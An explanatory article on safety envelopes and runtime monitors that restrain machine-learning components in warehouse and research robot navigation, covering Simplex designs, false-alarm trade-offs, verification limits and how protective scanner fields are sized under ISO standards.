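# Safety envelopes for machine-learning components in robot navigation, and why conventional ones constrain them too much

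## What is a safety envelope, and what does it do to a learned navigation component?

A safety envelope is a set of limits on how a machine may move. While the machine stays inside them, it cannot cause a defined harm, such as running into a person. Engineers put such limits on aircraft and factory machines long before either used machine learning. Envelopes matter more now because many robots learn part of their behaviour from data, and nobody can show in advance that a large neural network will act safely in every situation. An envelope removes most of the need to show this, because a separate, much simpler mechanism stops the robot when the network is about to drive it across a limit.

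Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, describes a warehouse robot that carries inventory between storage and picking stations around the clock, on floors where people also work. The slides set out a framework that Amazon Robotics was still developing. The robot normally drives at 1.5 to 2.0 metres per second, which is faster than most people walk. A laser scanner measures distances in all directions 30 times a second, a forward-facing camera records colour and depth, and a neural network combines their data into a picture of the surroundings.

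Suppose we extend Negri's design so that a neural network also proposes the route and speed, and a separate monitor with its own scanner can only brake. On an ordinary trip, the network proposes 1.8 metres per second down an aisle and the monitor does nothing. Then a picker steps out from behind a rack, and the monitor brakes the robot, whatever speed the network is proposing. Further on, the scanner registers a loose sheet of packing film hanging into the aisle as an object, and the monitor brakes again, this time unnecessarily.

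### Where learning enters the navigation system

Navigation software usually does four things. Perception turns raw sensor readings into obstacles and free space, localisation estimates where the robot is on its map, planning decides where to go, and control turns the plan into motor commands. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Motion Planning and Control for Mobile Robot Navigation Using Machine Learning*, explain that the classical design splits planning in two because computing fine-grained motion over a long distance all at once requires too much computation. A global planner first searches a coarse map for a path to the goal, typically with a shortest-path algorithm, and passes it on as a series of waypoints. A local planner then considers only the robot's immediate surroundings, in finer detail, and picks the forward speed and turning rate that will bring the robot to the next waypoint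 without hitting anything.

Learning can replace any part of this. Among the methods that Xiao and colleagues surveyed, the largest group uses networks that map sensor readings straight to motion commands. Others use networks to take over one subsystem, such as local planning, or only to improve a component inside it. Six years later, designs still vary widely. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that a robot's functions can share one model or be spread across learned and engineered parts. For cars, the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) shows a typical architecture with eight separate vision components, followed by localisation, planning and control modules that developers may or may not train from data.

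A learned component is any part of the navigation system whose behaviour comes from training. According to the National Academies report, the perception components "will never be perfect". Training data have gaps, and training favours common cases over rare ones. A network may also rely on an incidental feature of the data, as one did when it distinguished bears from dogs by the snow in the background.

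### Envelope, monitor and fallback

The learned component is meant to finish the task quickly, smoothly and reliably, while a separate function keeps the robot safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial written mainly with aircraft and spacecraft in mind, describes this function. It takes as inputs the robot's current state $x$ (its position, speed and so on) and the command $u_{\text{des}}$ proposed by the performance-seeking controller. It outputs the command $u_{\text{act}}$ that is sent to the motors. This command must keep the robot safe and, subject to that, should stay as close to $u_{\text{des}}$ as possible. Most of the time the two commands are identical.

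The safety monitor makes this comparison. It intervenes when it changes or replaces a command, and the trusted behaviour that takes over is called the fallback. Control engineers call the version that switches outright from one controller to another the Simplex architecture. The scheme does not depend on how the learned component works internally. Hobbs and colleagues consider this a main attraction because developers can retrain the network without verifying the monitor again, but they warn that a monitor does not remove the need for some confidence in the controller it restrains.

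An envelope can restrict the robot's state, its commands, or both. The mobile robot in *Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (2026) must stay within a circle fixed for each leg of its journey. A supervisor tracks the robot's distance from the centre and switches between four modes: run, warning, brake and safe return. If the robot comes too close to the boundary or the localisation looks faulty, the supervisor brakes it and then makes a predefined inspection site its new goal. Negri limits the warehouse robot's speed to 1.0 metre per second within two metres of a person and to 0.5 within one metre.

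Braking to a standstill is the most common fallback for wheeled robots. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) ranks four fallbacks for when a robot has no acceptable command left. The robot first tries a certified braking manoeuvre. If that fails, it backs up to the last state in which it still had an acceptable option, then searches more widely for a new plan, and finally asks a human operator to take over. The paper recommends that developers report how often each of these happens alongside the collision rate, because a robot that is safe only by constantly stopping is useless. Even a stop that works can keep a robot from finishing its task, as in a robot-arm experiment in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), where the protective stop sets the motion command to zero and locks the joints.

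What engineers have to prove depends on the safety-critical path, which is the chain of sensors, software and actuators whose failure could by itself cause harm. In the warehouse robot with its own monitor, the path runs from the monitor's scanner through the monitor to the brakes, and the network that proposes route and speed lies outside it. In the baseline design that Negri analyses, the stop command depends on the output of the learned perception system, so that system is on the safety-critical path even if nobody meant to put it there. In one of the hazard scenarios in the slides, the training data did not properly cover workers in yellow vests. The robot's picture of its surroundings is wrong and the stop command never comes, even though no component has broken down.

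### Two ways for a monitor to be wrong

*Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (2024) uses a two-by-two table to classify a robot monitor's decisions by whether the monitor intervenes and whether the run would have ended badly without intervention. Two of the four combinations are errors. The monitor can miss a danger, or it can make a needless intervention when the run would have ended safely anyway. Negri's slides list examples of both among their unsafe control actions. One is giving no stop command when a person is inside the braking distance, which the slides trace to injury or death. The other is stopping for too long when nobody is there, which they trace to lost operating time.

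Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, turn the two kinds of loss into quantities. Availability is the system's ability to perform its mission, and the availability cost of a monitor $m$ added to a learned perception function $f$ is

$$AC = \int_{\mathcal{D}} p(x)\,\bigl(R^{M}_{f}(x) - R^{M}_{(f,m)}(x)\bigr)\,dx .$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the range of situations the robot should handle, $p(x)$ is how likely each one is, and $R^{M}$ adds up the robot's progress on its mission from that moment to the end of the run, first without the monitor and then with it. A second score, $R^{S}$, adds up safety in the same way, and the monitor's safety gain is the average improvement in this score. The residual hazard is the hazard that remains compared with flawless perception. Separate scores are useful because a needless intervention sometimes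 reduces safety as well as delaying the robot. For example, a car's automatic emergency brake can cause severe harm when it fires wrongly (Rueß and Burton, 2022, *Safe AI*).

To tell a needless intervention from a useful one, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. In simulation, we can find out by rerunning the scenario with a different action. *Dual Stress* (2026) reran 85 simulated scenarios with full braking from the moment of the monitor's alarm, and the robot avoided the collision in 82 of them. This is good evidence that braking helped but weaker evidence that the alarm came at the right moment, because the study had not yet tested equally hard braking at moments when no alarm sounded. We can also repeat a run in which the monitor braked, this time without the brake, and see whether anything goes wrong.

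Needless stops are hard to identify on a real warehouse floor because nobody can replay the moment without the stop. A missed danger leaves an injured person or a dented rack, but a needless stop looks exactly like a successful one, since in both cases somebody was near, the robot halted and nobody got hurt. The definition also depends on hindsight. If a picker could have stepped forward but didn't, the stop counts as needless, even though no monitor could have known the picker would stay put. A monitor that protects people from what they might do will therefore always make some needless interventions.

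Other false alarms come from what the monitor measures. The monitor in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) looks for unfamiliar inputs as a sign that perception may be failing. In simulation, it occasionally triggered the fallback when the system would have stayed within its safety limits. The method could not then return to normal operation, so a single false alarm ended the normal run. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such monitors from traditional safety monitors, which check rules derived from a hazard analysis. Its test case is aircraft landing. A network may perform worse outside its intended conditions without causing any danger.

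A hypothetical map of the warehouse floor can show the trade-off between the two errors. It has one person at the center and a dot for each of several thousand encounters with the robot. If the encounter would have ended in contact, the dot is red and marks the last point at which braking would still have prevented it. If it would have ended well, the dot is grey and marks the closest the robot came. Most red dots are close to the person, with a few further out where somebody turned and walked straight at the robot. Grey dots are spread throughout the aisles.

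If the monitor brakes whenever the robot reaches a ring around the person, the envelope is the floor outside that ring. Every red dot outside the ring is a missed danger, and every grey dot inside it is a needless intervention. Widening the ring shrinks the envelope and takes in more dots of both colors. Catching the last few red dots causes many needless interventions, because they lie far out among the grey ones.

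This happens when engineers move the threshold of a given monitor. A monitor with better information, such as which way the person is walking, can do better on both counts, and a poor one can do badly on both. In the navigation tests of *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives*, one baseline stopped the robot whenever disagreement within an ensemble of models passed a threshold. Its rate of correct alarms was 1.92 per cent and its rate of needless ones was 12.31 per cent.

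### Physically safe, provably safe, permitted

People who argue about envelopes often use "safe" for three different sets of states.

The physically safe set, or safe set, contains every state from which some command that the robot can carry out will keep it out of harm indefinitely. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but it can't brake in time, so its state is outside the safe set. For the warehouse robot, the boundary depends on speed, brakes and floor (the stopping-distance calculation), and on how fast one assumes people can move.

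Engineers can rarely establish the whole of that set, but they can establish the part that is provably safe. Rueß and Burton define the safety envelope in these terms, as a subset of "known" safe states that the emergency manoeuvre never leaves. The provably safe set is smaller partly because a proof covers a particular fallback. If the fallback only brakes, the set excludes states from which the robot could have swerved clear but not stopped in time. A proof must also assume the worst case. Negri requires 95 per cent of stop commands to come within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person inside the braking distance, and all of them within 150. At 2.0 metres per second, the robot travels 10 centimetres in those extra 50 milliseconds, and the proof must allow for that distance at every stop, even though the great majority do not need it.

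The permitted set is the envelope that the product actually enforces. Negri's slides show how it differs from the other two sets. One constraint requires the robot to always keep more than its braking distance from any person, which stays close to the physics. Another limits its speed to 1.0 metre per second within two metres of a person. As worded, this limit applies even when the robot is driving away from the person's back and could not hit them. There may be good reasons for such a rule, since it is simple to check and people dislike fast machines close by, but it is not physically necessary in that case.

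If all goes well the sets nest:

$$\text{permitted} \subseteq \text{provably safe} \subseteq \text{physically safe}.$$

The set of states an envelope permits is not guaranteed to lie inside the physically safe set. If an engineer overestimates how well the robot brakes, the envelope will permit unsafe states. The complaint about conventional envelopes is the opposite, that the permitted set is often far smaller than the safe one. An envelope is conservative when it excludes states or commands that are in fact safe. Permissiveness is the extent to which a monitor lets the robot reach the states it needs for its task.

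*Resilience Revisited* (Trapp, 2025) illustrates the point with a car that needs 24.1 metres to brake at a deceleration that feels comfortable and 9.6 metres at one that is physically possible. *Safety-Counter-Player* (Trapp, Herd and Frank, 2025) proposes that the safety part of a system should intervene only when absolutely necessary, so that the performance-seeking part has more freedom. Without that freedom, a network may have learned to pass a standing picker smoothly and without danger, but the monitor still brakes the robot if the manoeuvre lies in the gap between the two sets. As the network improves, a larger share of the interventions is needless.

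## Why keep the learned component out of the safety-critical path?

Nobody knows how to show that a large network is safe enough for the safety-critical path, however well it drives. If a network has learned to pass a standing picker safely, the simplest way to end the needless braking would be to let the network decide when to brake, but that would put it on the safety-critical path, where someone would have to show that it is safe.

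Verification checks a program against a specification. The specification for a braking monitor fits in one sentence: if the scanner measures an object within the braking distance, command zero speed. A network that finds people in camera images has no comparable specification because nobody can define a person in terms of pixels, which is usually why engineers trained a network. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) lists what developers have to settle before they can verify a network, including what counts as a "correct" output, which range of inputs to evaluate and when verification is complete.

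Testing cannot replace the missing specification. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) note in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that researchers showed more than thirty years ago that testing alone cannot give enough assurance for safety-critical software. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a safety function fails dangerously no more than once in ten million hours, one would have to run a thousand robots around the clock for more than three years without a single failure. According to the National Academies, the best image classifier of 2025 was 97.0 per cent correct on ImageNet, a standard collection of test photographs. A wrong label on a photograph is not equivalent to a collision, but three errors in a hundred is still very far from one dangerous failure in ten million hours.

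Those three years of evidence would lose most of their value as soon as developers retrained the network, because retraining produces a different program. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that learned components change versions too quickly for anyone to recertify the whole control loop each time.

The hardware and software that run the network add risks of their own. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) point out in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* that networks usually run on Linux and on large software frameworks with many third-party parts, and that attackers can target all of these. The frameworks and processors are also optimised for average rather than worst-case response time, so even a correct command to brake may come late.

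Engineers therefore base the safety case, the documented argument that a robot is safe enough to operate, on a monitor that is small enough to verify and stays the same while the network changes. The main alternative is to train safe behaviour into the model itself. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, accept that this improves typical behaviour. They object, however, that when such a model meets a hazard it has not learned to handle, nothing outside the model can stop the action. Catastrophes are also rare in real-world training data, so the model gets the least training on the worst failures.

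### From Simplex to the safety envelope

This arrangement goes back to the Simplex architecture. According to Nesti and colleagues, Sha and colleagues proposed it in 1994 to try out new and complex controllers on safety-critical systems. A few years later, engineers were using it to update control software while the system ran, so frequent replacement of the complex controller was one of its purposes almost from the start.

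Simplex has three parts. The advanced controller performs well but has no guarantee. The baseline controller is simple, often doing little more than stopping the machine, and engineers can analyse it with classical methods. The decision module monitors the system and switches to the baseline controller while that controller can still recover the system. In the warehouse robot, these are the learned component, the fallback and the safety monitor. The switching limit depends on what the baseline controller can recover from, so improving the advanced controller does not change it.

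In *Towards integrating undependable self-adaptive systems in safety-critical environments*, Weiss, Schleiss and colleagues (2018) applied the same distrust to the computer that runs the controller. They were thinking of self-driving cars, whose AI software needs fast parallel processors. These processors come from consumer electronics and lack the safety mechanisms a car requires. The paper introduces "self-adaptation envelopes", which manage an undependable subsystem so that it can work and adapt to changing situations inside a dependable system. In a driving case study, the envelopes handled potential failures of AUTOSAR Adaptive, a software platform for high-performance car computers. Mario Trapp, a co-author, later co-wrote *Safety-Counter-Player*.

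International standards bodies recognise this arrangement but have not yet set rules for it. ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469 (2024) covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing safety functions, and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. The report therefore does not rule out a network inside a safety function, but it offers guidance rather than requirements. Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, an overview by a certification company, notes that the report does not map AI to safety integrity levels, which grade how reliably a safety function must work. A developer who puts a network inside a safety function has a list of methods but cannot use the report to determine which level the result has reached. A conventional monitor avoids this problem because the established functional-safety standards apply to it as they would on a robot without AI.

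The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a new project in May 2024, and the comment period on a committee draft of the examples closed in April 2026. The scope in BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance part again includes both a network within a safety function and a conventional safety function around an AI system.

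### Two rovers with a separate monitor

Two research groups have built this arrangement on the same commercial rover, the four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini. One focused on isolating the network and the other on proving the monitor correct.

Nesti and colleagues run both halves of the system on a single chip. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides one computer among several operating systems, gives each half its own processor cores and memory. The neural network runs in one half, the "rich domain". The other half, the "safe domain", reads the laser scanner, runs the monitor and controls the motors, so every command from the network has to pass through it.

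The rover drives along a laboratory corridor about 20 metres long with two bends. The safe domain reduces each laser scan to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to either side, and compares them with three nested zones. The rover may drive at up to 1.5 metres per second in the outermost zone and 1.0 in the middle one. It stops in the innermost zone, and an operator must acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again.

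The group tested the front zones by commanding a constant speed towards a wall, close to the rover's maximum of about 3 metres per second, and the zones slowed the rover in time. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within the 100 milliseconds between two scans. In another test, a simulated attacker doubled the network's output, which normally cannot exceed 1 metre per second. The rover began to weave, probably because the network had never driven that fast in training. The monitor capped its speed in the bends and near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the course without a safety stop.

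These are demonstrations in one corridor, not a statistical test. The side zones also have a weakness. The corridor is only about two metres wide, and the group kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops. They justify this partly by the network's top speed of 1 metre per second, at which the small zones are enough. The safety argument for the sides therefore depends on a property of the learned component, which the architecture was supposed to avoid, and the simulated attack removed that speed limit. The rover got through anyway, but one good run is much weaker evidence than a test at full speed.

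The same paper applies the architecture to a pendulum that a motor has to keep balanced upright. Here the monitor's limit comes from a calculation. The state $x$ consists of two angles and the speeds at which they change. The group estimated the states from which the fallback controller can bring the pendulum back upright, and approximated them from the inside by an ellipsoid:

$$x^{\top} P x < 1 .$$

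The matrix $P$ comes from an optimisation that makes the ellipsoid as large as possible. The network controls the pendulum while the left-hand side is below 1. When the value reaches 1, the fallback takes over, and the network regains control only once the value drops below 0.1, so that the two controllers do not keep alternating. The monitor also checks that the network's commands arrive on time. They are due every 4 milliseconds, and in 10,000 measurements the slowest took 3.98 milliseconds.

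Strictly, the monitor should check the predicted next state, because a bad command could carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the following check. The group left out the prediction because computing time was short, the ellipsoid is a coarse underestimate of the recoverable states, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. The conservative limit therefore made up for the missing prediction. Anyone who enlarged the ellipsoid to give the network more freedom would have to add the prediction.

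The trusted half is also larger than the word "monitor" suggests. On the rover, it used two of the four processor cores and ran a stripped-down Linux and ROS 2, a widely used collection of robot software that sometimes behaved unexpectedly. A full safety case would have to cover all of that.

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a monitor small enough to verify formally. The rover it monitors is meant for inspecting nuclear sites and must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within five centimetres. The monitor's only rule is to send a stop signal and record "stopped" when it registers "too close". A second small program between the route planner and the wheels either forwards the planner's speed command or replaces it with zero. The experiments use a standard planner, not a neural network, but the design treats it as equally untrusted.

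The group verified the rule with a model checker, a tool that explores every possible execution of a program. The property was

$$G\,(\text{too close} \rightarrow F\,\text{stopped}),$$

where $G$ means "always" and $F$ means "eventually". For the second program, they used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They proved that the output is zero whenever a stop request is in force, and that otherwise the planner's command passes through unchanged.

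The proofs leave out a good deal, most of which the group acknowledges. The model checker cannot express deadlines, so "immediately" became "eventually", and a monitor that waited an hour would satisfy the property. "Too close" and "stopped" are only entries in the program's memory, so the proof does not cover whether the scanner detected the obstacle or whether the wheels have stopped. The program records "stopped" itself after sending the signal. The Dafny proof covers a model of the second program but not the messaging software that carries its commands. Because the monitor and the planner share a computer and a scanner, a single fault could disable both.

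The proof does not cover the five centimetres either. At half a metre per second, a robot travels that far in a tenth of a second, the time between two scans on Nesti and colleagues' rover.

Testing makes up for part of this. In the laboratory, Benjumea and colleagues moved obstacles into the rover's way, and it stopped every time. In simulation, the monitor intervened so often that they had to retune the planner to keep its paths out of unsafe areas, and even then the monitor triggered several times. They warn that a stopped robot is not necessarily safe, for example if it has halted next to a hazard. Still, the separation gave them a monitor small enough to verify, whereas they could not have verified the planner this way.

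### A guarantee that holds for any network

Both designs are meant to let developers change the network without redoing the safety argument. Wan and colleagues worked out when this is possible, and found that one widely used kind of monitor prevents it.

This kind of monitor tests each proposed action separately. Suppose engineers have calibrated it so that it wrongly admits an unsafe action 5 per cent of the time. That may be tolerable for a single proposal, but many learned planners propose again after a rejection, or generate a batch of candidates and use one that passes. Now put the robot in a situation where every candidate is unsafe, and let the errors of the test be independent. The monitor rejects one candidate with probability 0.95 and ten in a row with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. The probability that it admits at least one unsafe action in $k$ tries, with an error rate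 of $\alpha$, is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^{k},$$

which gives 0.40 for ten tries and 0.92 for fifty. The planner does not have to be malicious for this to happen. It only has to keep trying.

The figures depend on how the errors are related. If the same sensor error makes the test wrong about every candidate, fifty tries are no worse than one. The probability reaches 0.50 after only ten tries if the errors never coincide. Engineers seldom know which case they are in, so they cannot infer from the 5 per cent rate for a single proposal how often the robot will carry out an unsafe one.

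The remedy is for the monitor to work out the whole set of actions it would accept, whatever the network proposes. Call this set $\hat{A}$, and let $A_{\text{viable}}(x)$ be the actions that are really acceptable in state $x$, in the sense that they cause no violation and leave the fallback able to take over. The monitor is setwise sound when

$$\hat{A} \subseteq A_{\text{viable}}(x)$$

holds with a stated high probability. The set as a whole must contain no unacceptable action, which is a stronger demand than a low error rate for each action taken singly.

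This is the right condition because the robot can carry out an unacceptable proposal only if the set contains it, which makes the set unsound. Whenever the set is unsound, some possible network would pick the unacceptable proposal from it. The worst possible network therefore causes the robot to carry out an unacceptable proposal exactly as often as the set contains one.

The monitor must also be the only route to the motors. Under this no-bypass rule, the robot carries out a proposal that lies in the set and switches to the fallback otherwise. Wan and colleagues then bound the probability of any safety violation over $T$ decisions:

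$$P(\text{violation}) \;\le\; \Gamma + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t + \eta .$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the probability that the robot's true state ever lies outside the monitor's estimated range, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the probability that, at decision $t$, the monitor's calculation admits an action that is unacceptable for some state in that range. $\eta$ is the risk left over from the design stage, such as the risk that the fallback does not work as certified. No term in the bound refers to the network, so the bound still holds if the network is retrained, replaced with a completely different one, or controlled by an attacker. A bad network makes the robot switch to the fallback more often, which reduces its utility without weakening the safety bound.

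The middle term can grow quickly. A monitor that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, and an error probability of one in a million for each adds up to 3.6 per cent. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a deterministic check, such as comparing a speed with a limit calculated in advance, designed so that every $\varepsilon_t$ is zero. All the statistical risk then comes from estimating the robot's state. The check admits only actions that are acceptable for every state the estimate cannot rule out, so a vague estimate leaves the network few actions to choose from. (A second theorem shows that no monitor can escape this trade-off when its sensors cannot tell a safe situation from a dangerous one.)

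The rover's front zones fit these conditions fairly well. A fixed rule turns measured distances into a speed limit, and the network can command the motors only through that rule. The side zones do not fit, because they are known to be large enough only for a slow network.

The theorem has been proved mathematically but not tested on a robot, and it rests on the easily overlooked assumption that the figure for $\Gamma$, too, holds for every network. If engineers calibrate the state estimate on runs with one network, a later network may take the robot into situations that the calibration did not cover, even if it drives better. Developers can therefore replace the network freely only if the estimate's error bound comes from the sensors themselves and not from the old network's runs.

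### What the robot gains and gives up

Winther and Fredriksen argue that efforts to make AI itself safe often start from the wrong question, because people usually want AI for reasons other than safety. Their example is a modern car, which uses camera images for adaptive cruise control, blind-spot warnings, lane keeping and collision avoidance. Only the last two are truly safety functions. A network can make cruise control smoother without being certified, because collision avoidance, which can run on radar and simple rules, keeps the car safe. If the network misbehaves, it triggers the safety function. The car is then unreliable but not dangerous, and engineers need much weaker evidence to deal with unreliability.

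They also propose a way to limit the unreliability. If a system already has an independent safety function, developers can keep the old control software when they add the network, and add a second monitor that returns control to the old software when the network performs badly. A warehouse robot built this way might switch to its conventional planner and steer around a rack before the protective stop activates. Because this second monitor protects availability rather than people, it does not need the same assurance as the first. The network could even keep learning during operation.

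If a system has no independent safety function, the monitor and the old software must also provide safety. Winther and Fredriksen consider this workable when the system changes slowly enough for the handover to happen in time.

Their argument is weaker where conventional technology cannot perform the safety function. For lane keeping, they suggest a cable in the road that the car can detect, which is more practical in a warehouse than across a national road network. They concede that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, as in autonomous driving, and that developers who let it perform safety functions may be unable to proceed if they cannot assure it.

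A separate monitor also prevents only the harms that somebody has defined for it. Kim and colleagues give the example of a robot handing someone a knife, a danger that a filter for physical limits cannot detect. Similarly, a monitor that measures only distances would let a warehouse robot park in front of an emergency exit.

For navigation, the main drawback is the limit on how the monitor can use information from the network. Suppose the monitor skipped its check whenever the network reported high confidence. A faulty network might report high confidence all the time, and then the monitor would guarantee nothing. Wan and colleagues use this case to show that a network may shrink the set of permitted actions, but may enlarge it only if someone can show that the larger set is sound whatever the network reports. In the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*,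 the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich describes a self-driving car that slows down and takes more pictures when a learned component reports high uncertainty. This preserves the guarantee because it only makes the car more careful.

A network with a camera might recognise the loose packing film in the warehouse aisle almost every time, and the robot could then drive on safely, but the monitor has only its scanner, so it brakes. The rover of Nesti and colleagues has the same division. Its camera images go only to the rich domain, because distances estimated from images are less accurate and the networks that process the images are hard to assure. Winther and Fredriksen make the general point that "the smartness of the AI is limited by the monitor". Engineers who want the robot to drive past the film can either assure the network that recognises it, which puts that network back on the safety-critical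 path, or give the monitor a better sensor of its own.

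## How large must the protected zone around a moving robot be?

A monitor that cannot tell packing film from a person has to stop the robot before it reaches either one. The monitor's usual sensor is a safety laser scanner, which measures distances by timing the reflections of light pulses. A rotating mirror sweeps the beam through a single plane. Engineers draw zones in that plane, called fields, and the scanner switches an output when something appears inside one. According to *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* (2021), an article by the scanner manufacturer SICK, vehicles that rely on contact strips have to drive slowly enough to stop after touching somebody. A scanner lets them drive faster, provided its field reaches far enough ahead.

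### Protective fields and warning fields

Any object that the scanner detects in the inner zone, called the protective field, triggers a protective stop. *Field switching and Personnel detection*, a support page from the mobile robot maker MiR, puts the detection threshold at a width of about 70 millimetres, so a shin or a sheet of packing film would stop the robot. MiR also warns that the fields do not account for people's feet, which the robot may drive over, so staff should wear safety shoes.

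The warning field surrounds the protective field, and an object in it makes the robot slow down so that it seldom has to stop. In the robot-arm cells of *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the arm's speed falls linearly from its normal value at the outer edge of the warning field to zero at the edge of the protective field. The researchers found this sufficient, and a safety assessor can easily follow it.

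The fields change as the robot moves. A scanner stores many sets of fields and selects one according to inputs such as the speed measured at the wheels. On MiR's robots, the protective field grows with speed, is larger when the robot carries a load, and bends in the direction of a turn. A straight field would cover floor that a turning robot is about to leave and miss some of the floor it is about to enter.

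Misuraca's thesis on automated guided vehicles, *Design, evaluation and possible alternatives for AGV safety systems*, treats stopping the robot and switching its protective field to match its speed as two separate safety functions. If a fast robot keeps its low-speed field, it will stop too late even if the scanner works perfectly. Misuraca assigns both functions performance level d, which allows between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per ten million hours. Misuraca judged that a heavy vehicle can injure someone seriously, that people are often near it, and that they can sometimes get out of the way. Slowing down in the warning field is less critical, because a robot that fails to slow down still has its full-speed protective field active and will stop.

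After a protective stop, MiR's robots wait until the active field has been clear for at least two seconds. A picker who crosses the aisle in one second therefore delays the robot for longer than the crossing takes. If the film keeps hanging in the field, the robot remains stopped.

### Two standards, one of which takes precedence

The standard for these machines, ISO 3691-4 (ISO's *Industrial trucks*, 2023), covers driverless industrial trucks, including autonomous mobile robots in warehouses and factories. It excludes trucks meant for public zones, which untrained people may enter. DIN's *Industrial trucks* (2026) lists a draft of the next edition, which was open for public comment until 9 September 2026.

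*ISO 3691-4:2023*, a summary of the standard by the American standards institute ANSI, gives the most important rule for sizing the field. The brakes must be able to stop the truck within the operating range of its system for detecting people. The manufacturer has to specify this for factors such as speed, friction, floor, gradient and load. The truck must also stop if it exceeds its rated speed, since a field calculated for 1.5 metres per second is not guaranteed to be large enough at 2. The standard defines truck speed as the speed of the fastest-moving point of the truck and its load, which in a tight turn may be the corner of a pallet.

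ISO 13855, whose third edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), applies to machinery in general. It gives the separation distance, the shortest distance between the place where a protective device triggers and the hazard that will stop people from reaching the hazard before it ceases. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses the standard's basic formula to place a light curtain in front of a humanoid:

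$$S = K\,T_{\text{total}} + C .$$

$K$ is the person's approach speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2.0 for a reaching hand. $T_{\text{total}}$ is the time from detection until the machine has stopped, and $C$ is the distance a hand or arm can get past the sensor before the sensor triggers.

The basic formula describes a person approaching a stationary machine. The 2024 edition adds a "dynamic separation distance" for mobile machines, including a version for when the person's direction of approach is unknown.

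A standard for a particular type of machine takes precedence over a general one. Under ISO 13855, designers use the distance in the machine-specific standard if there is one, and the formulas in ISO 13855 if there is not. The machine-specific standard may state a distance directly or refer back to ISO 13855. For a warehouse robot, designers therefore start from the rule in ISO 3691-4 that the robot must be able to stop within its detection range.

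### From speed to field length

Suppose the robot is driving at speed $v$ when somebody standing in the aisle comes within range of the protective field. For the response time $T$, nothing changes. The scanner has to register the person, the safety controller has to react and the brakes have to engage, and meanwhile the robot covers a distance $vT$. It then slows at a constant deceleration $a$. Stopping takes $v/a$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, which adds $v^2/(2a)$. With an allowance $Z$ for measurement error, the field must have the length

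$$D = vT + \frac{v^2}{2a} + Z .$$

(ISO 13855 uses the letter $T$ for the whole time until the hazard has ceased. Here it ends when the brakes take hold.)

For a robot with $v = 1.5$ m/s, $T = 0.3$ s, $a = 1.0$ m/s² and $Z = 0.2$ m, this gives

$$D = 0.45 + 1.125 + 0.2 = 1.775 \text{ m}.$$

The speed is the low end of the normal range for Negri's warehouse robot. The other three values are round figures for illustration. For a real robot, engineers would have to establish each of these quantities and use the least favourable value in its range.

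The worst-case speed is the fastest one at which the field will be active. Fields change in steps, so a field used from 1.0 to 1.5 metres per second must be long enough for 1.5 metres per second. At 1.1 metres per second the robot needs only 1.135 metres, but the field still extends 1.775 metres ahead of it.

If the stop command took 150 milliseconds, the longest that Negri allows, the response time of 0.3 seconds would leave another 150 milliseconds for the brakes to take hold. ISO 13855 defines the response time of a safeguard as a maximum, typically including tolerances. By default, a safety scanner reacts only after it detects an object in two successive sweeps, but engineers can require more sweeps so that dust or welding sparks do not stop the robot. At 30 sweeps a second, two more would add 67 milliseconds to the response time, in which the robot travels another 10 centimetres.

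The calculation uses the deceleration that engineers can guarantee with the heaviest load, the slipperiest floor, the steepest slope and worn wheels. If they used the average deceleration instead, a large share of stops would be longer than calculated. One metre per second squared is about a tenth of the acceleration due to gravity, and the same robot might well brake twice as hard on a dry floor with no load. SICK notes that the stopping distance is usually the largest item in the calculation and the one that varies most.

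The last term, $Z$, is the easiest to forget. DGUV's *Using laser scanners* (2015), from the German statutory accident insurers, reports a study of scanners on transport vehicles and industrial trucks, which found that users often ignored the manufacturer's instructions to add a supplementary distance or poorly understood how scanners work. The scatter in a scanner's readings depends on the object's reflectivity and distance, the temperature, and the age of the scanner's parts. Without the allowance, the scanner may miss someone in a strip along the edge of the field. The same error also causes needless interventions. If the field reaches too close to a rack, the scanner occasionally registers the rack as inside it, so the aisle has to be wider than the field.

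The calculation combines all four unfavourable values, and the monitor cannot detect when the floor is dry, so the robot will usually stop well short of the person.

The formula also works in the other direction. If $L$ is the length of clear floor ahead, solving for the speed gives

$$v_{\max} = -aT + \sqrt{a^2T^2 + 2a\,(L - Z)} .$$

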